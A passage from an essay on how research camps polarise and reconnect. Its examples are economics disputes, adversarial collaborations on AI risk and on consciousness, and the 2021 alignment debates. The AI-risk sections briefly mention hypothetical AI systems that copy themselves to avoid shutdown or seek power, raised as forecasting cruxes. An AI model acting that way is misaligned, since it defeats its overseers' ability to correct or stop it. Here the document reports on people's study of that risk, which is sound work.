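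Fama's essay, on the Kent Clark Center's *Bailouts and Stimulus Plans* page, starts from an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

private investment = private savings + corporate savings + government savings

Government savings are negative when the government runs a deficit. As another Econlib post summarises the argument, if the deficit rises and private saving doesn't change, investment must fall. Cochrane wrote that each extra dollar of public spending must mean one less dollar of private spending, and called this "just accounting" (quoted in Econlib, 2009).

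Krugman replied that they had committed "one of the most basic fallacies in economics", in a post reproduced in *A Dark Age of macroeconomics?* (2009). The two sides of an identity are always equal, but the identity doesn't determine which quantities change to keep them equal. In the example below, the government of a country with no foreign trade raises its spending from 10 to 15 and borrows the difference. Taxes stay at 10, and private saving includes what companies save.

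| | Before | If investment falls | If income rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Private investment | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Consumption | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Total income | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Private saving | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Private saving minus the deficit | 20 | 15 | 20 |

Investment equals private saving minus the deficit in every column, so the identity holds whether the new spending displaces private spending completely or not at all. In the last column, the government has hired people who were out of work, and they spend half of their extra income and save the rest. An economist who expects the middle column needs a reason why income can't rise. She might say that the economy already employs everyone, or use Barro's argument that people who foresee higher taxes will save more and spend less now. These are claims about behaviour, and evidence can count against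 them, so "just accounting" was wrong as a defence of the Treasury view.

It is less clear that the two men had forgotten this. Fama acknowledges in his opening paragraphs that government actions affect the quantities in the equation. Greg Mankiw of Harvard, a New Keynesian who had doubts about the stimulus, thought Fama was using the classical model, in which government spending completely displaces private spending (Mankiw (2009), in *Fama on Fiscal Stimulus*). Brad DeLong of Berkeley replied that Fama was using no model and had made a mistake.

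Cochrane has the better defence. He begins his essay *Fiscal Stimulus, Fiscal Inflation, or Fiscal Fallacies?* (Kent Clark Center) by granting that a government can raise demand if it pays for its spending with newly created money. In a note added after the criticism, he told Krugman and DeLong to keep reading, because a later section dealt with what happens when people suddenly want to hold more money. A reader commenting on Econlib had already pointed to that section on 27 January 2009, so Cochrane didn't invent it afterwards. His post *Stimulus and Etiquette* (2012) correctly explains how income adjusts in a Keynesian model until saving equals investment, but he had been arguing about it for three years by then, so the post is poor evidence of what he knew at the start.

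By September 2009 Krugman was writing of a "Dark Age" in which economists had lost hard-won knowledge. His most telling example was Cochrane's remark that Keynesian ideas were not part of what anybody had taught graduate students since the 1960s. Krugman pointed out that Princeton, MIT and Harvard were teaching them. Cochrane may have meant only the older Keynesian models, and he complained that Krugman relied on stray quotations from the press. He also denied that anyone had claimed that public spending can never raise employment. His essay did include exceptions, so he was strictly right, but a reader who stopped at "just accounting" could easily have concluded that he was making that claim.

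Cochrane could be careless too. In his 2012 post he wrote that Krugman thought Greece should spend more, and a commenter replied that the column he linked to contained no such claim.

Lack of practice could explain the lapses just as well as disengagement. Both schools had left recessions to central banks for about 20 years, so few people in either had much practice arguing about public spending. Simon Wren-Lewis of Oxford discusses both unfamiliarity and ideology in *Mistakes and ideology in macroeconomics* (Mainly Macro, 2012). He agrees with Cochrane that New Keynesian theory had mostly been about monetary policy, at least when nothing limited what central banks could do. Quiggin (2009) points to party politics, which was more bitter in the United States than in most places. But politics can't explain all the criticism, since the Econlib writer who found Fama's argument vapid also opposed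 a big stimulus.

The exchange is better evidence of hasty reading than of lost knowledge. Old reading lists and examination papers would be a fairer test. Krugman's charge would be much stronger if they showed that freshwater departments had stopped teaching the difference between an identity and a theory before 2008, while saltwater departments had not. The public insults also made the two schools seem more cut off from each other than they were. Cochrane wrote that he had productive discussions with several supporters of stimulus, including Christina and David Romer, and that nobody had called anyone a moron.

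### Heterodox economists and their institutions

Heterodox economists include Marxists, institutionalists (who emphasise law and custom) and post-Keynesians (who think the New Keynesians gave up the most important parts of Keynes). From the 1960s they founded associations such as the Association for Evolutionary Economics and the Union for Radical Political Economics. They then started the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* in 1977 and the *Journal of Post Keynesian Economics* in 1978.

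Frederic Lee, a post-Keynesian who helped to organise these networks, argued in *A History of Heterodox Economics* (2009) that mainstream economists had pushed heterodox economists out through decisions about jobs, publications and funding. In Britain, for instance, panels of academics graded each department's publications, and public funding depended on the grades. Lee thought that the economics panels favoured mainstream journals and that departments therefore stopped hiring people who published elsewhere. He was a participant in the dispute, and it was easier for him to document who lost out than to show that their work deserved better.

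In 2003 the University of Notre Dame in Indiana split its economics department in two. The department had an unusual number of heterodox members, and administrators wanted more publications in leading journals. A new mainstream department took over the graduate programme, while most of the heterodox economists went into a Department of Economics and Policy Studies, which the university closed in 2010.

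This schism gave the smaller camp a name and offices, but an administration that preferred the other camp still controlled its future. Lucas had joked in his 1979 talk that the only way to get a 60-year-old Keynesian is to produce a 30-year-old one and wait. Unlike the saltwater economists of the 1980s, Notre Dame's heterodox economists had no doctoral students and so could not train successors.

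Many mainstream economists explain the separation more simply, by arguing that most heterodox work isn't good enough. They say it too often lacks a precise model or a test that it could fail, and that the mainstream still listens to good criticism. For example, Robert Shiller of Yale argued for decades that investors behave irrationally. Fama dismissed such findings as "curiosity items", but Shiller kept his post and his audience. Heterodox economists can reply that Shiller used the mainstream's mathematical and statistical language, and that the mainstream excludes them by requiring it.

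Both explanations may be true, and each can reinforce the other. A camp without students, grants or good datasets will probably produce weaker work, which will then seem to justify the refusal to hire its members. Rankings can't separate the two explanations because they depend on journals and citations that the mainstream largely controls. Aigner (2021) examined 3.8 million citations among 453,863 articles in 477 journals and confirmed that citations are highly concentrated. D'Ippoliti found that economists are more likely to cite people whose political views are close to their own, and that this affects how many citations an author receives.

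Citation percentages can also mislead because the camps differ so much in size. Suppose 950 mainstream and 50 heterodox articles each cite 20 others without regard to camp. Each camp will cite the other 950 times, but those citations will make up only 5% of the mainstream total and 95% of the heterodox total. If heterodox articles instead cited mainstream work 500 times and mainstream articles cited heterodox work 50 times, the heterodox camp would be reading the mainstream far more than the mainstream read it, like the marginalised group in Wu's simulations.

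*Citation Patterns in Economics and Beyond* (Aistleitner, Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2018) examines the charge that mainstream economics is self-referential and closed to outsiders. Because every discipline mostly cites itself, the paper compares economics with other disciplines. But citation counts cannot show whether economists who don't cite heterodox work have read it and found it poor or have never looked at it.

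The best argument that separation protected valuable ideas comes from work on financial crises. The post-Keynesian Hyman Minsky argued that long calm periods encourage risky borrowing and so lead to crashes, and his work drew wide attention only after 2007. Yet mainstream economists had also studied bank runs and collapsing credit, including Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the crisis. Raghuram Rajan of Chicago warned of growing financial risks at a 2005 conference, where almost everyone present mocked him, including the saltwater economist Larry Summers. Rajan's post at a leading department and his audience of the most powerful people in his field did little to get his warning accepted.

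### The same statement under different names

To separate the quality of an idea from the standing of its author, Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, showed economists the same statements with different names attached. In their online experiment, 2,425 economists in 19 countries read statements by prominent economists on various topics and reported how far they agreed. For each statement, participants were randomly shown a mainstream author's name, the name of someone less mainstream or outside the mainstream, or no name. They didn't know that the names varied.

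Participants agreed significantly less with a statement when a less mainstream name replaced a mainstream one as its source. Yet 82% of them said that people should judge a statement only by its content, according to a summary in Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased, who'd have thought it?* (2019). The drop in agreement is direct evidence that people discount statements by source, which O'Connor and Weatherall had to assume in their simulations.

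A statistically significant effect can be small. With about 800 people seeing each version of a statement, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would pass the usual significance test, and pooling several statements would make even smaller differences detectable.

Javdani and Chang tested in three ways whether participants were reasonably trusting authors with good records, and rejected that explanation. If names supplied useful information, participants should have been less sure of their ratings without them, but their confidence didn't change. Specialists should have needed the names less than other economists did, but the names affected both groups about equally. The effect also differed substantially with participants' politics, which it shouldn't have if they were all making the same honest estimate of an author's reliability.

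The last result is the most convincing, though people on the left and right might sincerely disagree about who is reliable. The result for specialists is weaker, because they know more about each author's record as well as the subject. People may also report much the same confidence whatever they have just read.

A name can also change what a statement means. If a Marxist and a Chicago economist each say that markets need better rules, a reader will expect them to have very different rules in mind, and may agree with one and not the other without any bias. This is most likely when the statement is vague. The results may also depend on which economists chose to take part. Chang is a prominent critic of mainstream economics, and the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* published the study, so some mainstream economists will presumably discount it.

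The simulated researchers in O'Connor and Weatherall's model discount experimental results, whereas these economists were rating opinions. A closer test would attribute the same finding to different people, such as an estimate of how many jobs a higher minimum wage destroys, and measure how far economists moved their own estimates towards it.

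## What happens when camps start talking again

Two camps can resume contact and still learn nothing from each other if people trust a claim less because of who made it, as economists did in Javdani and Chang's experiment. Adversarial collaboration tries to prevent this by having opponents design a test together and agree what each result would mean before seeing any. This makes it harder for either side to reject the method later because it dislikes the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term, according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a forum post that called for such a project on the risk of AI destroying humanity.

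Opponents first have to agree on what they are measuring. Otherwise, each camp could measure something different and claim to be right. Political psychologists have long argued over whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than other people. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry* (2025), Bowes and colleagues brought rival researchers together to test this on 6,181 Americans. Their shared definition of rigidity was changing one's beliefs less in response to evidence.

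### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. The specialists thought AI was much more dangerous than the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had been new to the subject and needed more time.

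FRI tested that explanation in April and May 2023, in a project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

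| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

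An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Severe harm also included halving the population or making people's lives very bad.

Even the five-point fall may not have resulted from argument. Six worried experts lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried experts started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent animals.

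The study had 22 hand-picked participants and no comparison group that worked alone, so it is weak evidence about contact between camps in general. But it counts against the idea that these two camps disagreed only because they had not listened to each other.

### Why an agreed test may not bring people together

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the main issue. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR (which tests AI systems) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

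A hypothetical example shows how a good test can leave so much disagreement. A worried expert puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that METR will find the dangerous ability, and would move to 35% if it did and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 1%. He thinks there is a 10% chance that METR will find the ability, and would move to 5.5% if it did and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between them is now 24 percentage points. It would shrink to 14.5 if METR didn't find the ability, but grow to 29.5 if it did, even though both people would have raised their estimates.

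The groups also tended to care about different evidence. The worried experts' best cruxes mostly concerned alignment research, while the sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power. Answering one group's questions would often not have persuaded the other.

### What has moved the forecasters since

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four benchmarks, while specialists had given 24.6%. For the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped.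 Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most.

This doesn't show that the specialists were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with how dangerous they thought AI was.

Superforecasters have since moved closer to experts on AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel twice, nine months apart, to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap roughly halved. In the next survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (FRI, 2026), superforecasters were slightly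 more pessimistic than experts about a smaller disaster. They gave a 70% chance, against the experts' 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

The camps of 2023 may still disagree, because this panel contains different people. Its experts gave a 5% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, whereas the worried experts of 2023 had ended at 20% for a much worse outcome. The gap between experts and superforecasters therefore depends heavily on which experts are asked. Still, the superforecasters changed their forecasts while AI was visibly improving, and they could see that improvement without having to trust an opponent.

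### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

Consciousness science is a small field with too many theories. A 2022 review listed 22, and a broader count in 2024 found more than 200, according to PsyPost. Two of the best known differ on where in the brain consciousness arises. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think this network lies mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front.

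Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. They set out their predictions in Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues' *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Then 256 people looked at pictures of faces, objects and letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while researchers recorded their brain activity by one of three methods. The theories' supporters took no part in collecting or analysing the data. The neutral teams refined their analysis on a third of it and tested the predictions on the rest.

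Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported trouble for both theories:

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | Best at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | They could tell faces from objects in both places, but mostly couldn't tell which way a face was turned from prefrontal activity |
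| What happens while the picture stays on? | Activity continues at the back | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it goes | Activity continued at the back, and the second burst was generally missing |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise categories | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between frontal and early visual areas |

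*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out that the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared, so GNWT's supporters can't easily blame the missing burst on insensitive instruments. The lack of lasting synchrony was a serious problem for IIT, which says that a network is conscious because of the connections within it.

The consortium declared no winner. GNWT's supporters published their own reading of the data, and IIT's supporters counted two of their three predictions as successes. The test mostly narrowed the claims about the brain that each theory can support. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the theories' mathematical or computational cores are hard to test directly, so theorists can revise the brain location they propose and keep the core. The risks were also unequal, because failing the first prediction would have counted heavily against GNWT but not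 against IIT, whose supporters did not consider it critical.

### The pseudoscience letter

The consortium announced its first results in June 2023. At the same event, the neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would by then have found the seat of consciousness in the brain. Nautilus links the concession to the results. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated IIT as a leading theory that had passed a test, when the experiments had not tested its core claims.

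They had a point about the core, as Ferrante and colleagues later acknowledged. But Ferrante and colleagues wrote the same of GNWT, so it is a poor reason to single out IIT. Using the label also went further than criticizing an experiment. It meant telling readers to distrust whatever IIT's supporters might report in future, which is how an echo chamber works.

The letter shows that a joint test can make a wider field angrier, perhaps by drawing attention to the theories chosen for it. Most signatories had not taken part in the testing, so the letter is weak evidence of how it affected those who had. Many of the participants are still working together. Giulio Tononi, who proposed IIT, and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop GNWT, are both authors of Gibbons, McBride and colleagues' *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026),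 which describes planned tests on monkeys and mice. The collaboration apparently changed none of the leading theorists' minds, but it kept some of them agreeing on new experiments.

### Neutral reviewers and brokers

O'Connor and Weatherall proposed a neutral review for the Lyme disease dispute. In their model with *m* = 2, a reviewer with a credence of 0.5 can influence camps at 0.1 and 0.9 that ignore each other, but her results have only a fifth of their full effect on each. If those results raise her credence to 0.7, she has three times as much influence on the camp at 0.9 and none on the camp at 0.1. Because reaching a conclusion can cost a reviewer her influence on one camp, there is good reason to get both camps to approve the method first.

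The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now publishes forecasts from AI models, a less usual kind of outsider. In FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four models gave a median 6% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% from its human experts. The best models are now about as accurate as superforecasters on FRI's benchmark. But anyone who distrusts AI companies may also distrust their models' forecasts of AI risk. The four models' forecasts also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

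Brokers can succeed where neutral reviewers fail because each camp already regards them as one of its own. In FRI's 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would assume that trusted colleagues had learned something. If so, one respected sceptic who became worried might move other sceptics more than a much stronger argument from the opposing camp.

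### Shared measures and joint statements

Camps can follow a shared benchmark without having to trust each other. METR measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability. In spring 2026, FRI's experts and superforecasters made almost the same prediction for the end of the year (3.4 and 3.5 hours). Within weeks, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. But people who agree about a score can still disagree about what follows from it. METR (2025) describes significant disagreement over what measurements of AI's research abilities imply. METR also worked with FRI on a pilot survey that asked 18 people what they would expect after various hypothetical results.

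Camps can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about what will happen. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts slower change. The two teams then wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI companies should be open about their work and submit to independent audits. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, describes their biggest disagreement, over whether AI will soon enter a loop of improving itself, as "paradigmatic". The joint article didn't resolve that dispute, but it gave legislators a list of measures that both teams support.

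### Adding ties between camps

The most direct way to reconnect camps is to create new ties between their members. *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action* (Frei, Everall and Ringsmuth, 2023) simulates 1,089 people with opinions between −1 (against cooperating to protect a shared resource) and 1 (fully in favour). At each step, one person hears from a neighbour and may then replace one of their ties with a new one. In "bridge rewiring", the new tie always goes to someone in a different part of the network who holds the opposite opinion.

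Bridge rewiring brought people to agreement faster than leaving the network alone. Linking like-minded friends of friends slowed agreement. In further simulations, distance in the network hardly mattered, since a tie to a friend of a friend worked just as well if the two people disagreed. The new ties shortened the period of polarisation but did not lower its peak.

These results depend on a small push towards cooperation, which represents influences such as laws and the media. With the average settings and no random noise, an opponent at −1 who hears from a supporter at 1 moves to 0, while a supporter who hears from an opponent stays at 1. Without the push, neither moves. If the push were away from cooperation, the same ties would spread opposition.

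Frei and colleagues also assume that new ties last, though they acknowledge that people who disagree tend to avoid each other. As in the bounded-confidence models, agreement doesn't mean the group has found the truth. And if two research camps distrusted each other as much as those in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, neither side would initially believe anything it heard through a new tie.

### The alignment debates of 2021

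In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published long written conversations between him and other alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo. They argued about how hard alignment would be and how suddenly AI would become powerful. One forum user later called it a waste that nobody had systematically used the community's own methods for resolving disagreements, such as double crux, in which two people look for a claim that would change both their minds about the main question and then investigate it.

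FRI's participants spent eight weeks on a similar search, and one of their best questions would have closed only about 5% of the gap. So structured methods might not have brought Yudkowsky and Christiano much closer to agreement, but they could still have saved readers a lot of time by showing where the two differed.

The debate produced one prediction that anybody could check. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. After AI reached that standard, someone who had trusted the two equally should have favoured Yudkowsky's view of AI progress by about two to one. This shift is modest and has little bearing on whether alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks.

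### When contact isn't worth it

Talking takes time from other work. If FRI's medians were typical, its 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours in total, more than half a working year for one person. AI may reduce this burden. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it to help opposing scientists. But a researcher who expects an opponent to argue in bad faith has good reason to spend the time elsewhere. About half of the experts in the 2022 tournament dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who finish a long exchange may be unusually willing to listen.

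Giving each side equal space can mislead onlookers. FRI's two groups of 11 worked for studying a disagreement, but pairing 11 climate scientists with 11 people who deny that emissions warm the planet would make a settled question look open. Choosing two theories of consciousness out of at least 22 also made those two look more important.

Contact can also leave a field with fewer independent lines of work. If every camp adopts the same experiment, its faults affect them all. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the Cogitate results reveal more about the field's measurements than about its theories. Disagreement also helps when opinions are combined. In FRI's tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. People who have talked each other into agreement may make the same mistakes, so combining their opinions would cancel out fewer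 errors.

### Sharing data or only opinions

Suppose two researchers start with a credence of 0.5 in a theory, run separate experiments, and each reach 0.7. If they share only their opinions and take the average, they both stay at 0.7. If they share their data, each dataset multiplies the odds by 7/3, and both should move to 0.84. But if they had unknowingly analysed the same data, 0.7 would be right, and they can't tell from their opinions alone which case they are in.

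FRI's participants mostly exchanged arguments and forecasts and hardly changed their views, while Cogitate's members produced new data and had to make concessions on specific claims. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody can run an experiment on extinction by 2100. Even so, more of the AI dispute may be open to evidence than its tone suggests. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI, traces disagreements over existential risk mainly to beliefs about cause and effect and less to moral values.

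Sharing data also requires much less goodwill than talking. Ferrante and colleagues made their full dataset public, so even someone who signed the letter against IIT can test the theory's predictions without speaking to anyone who believes in it.
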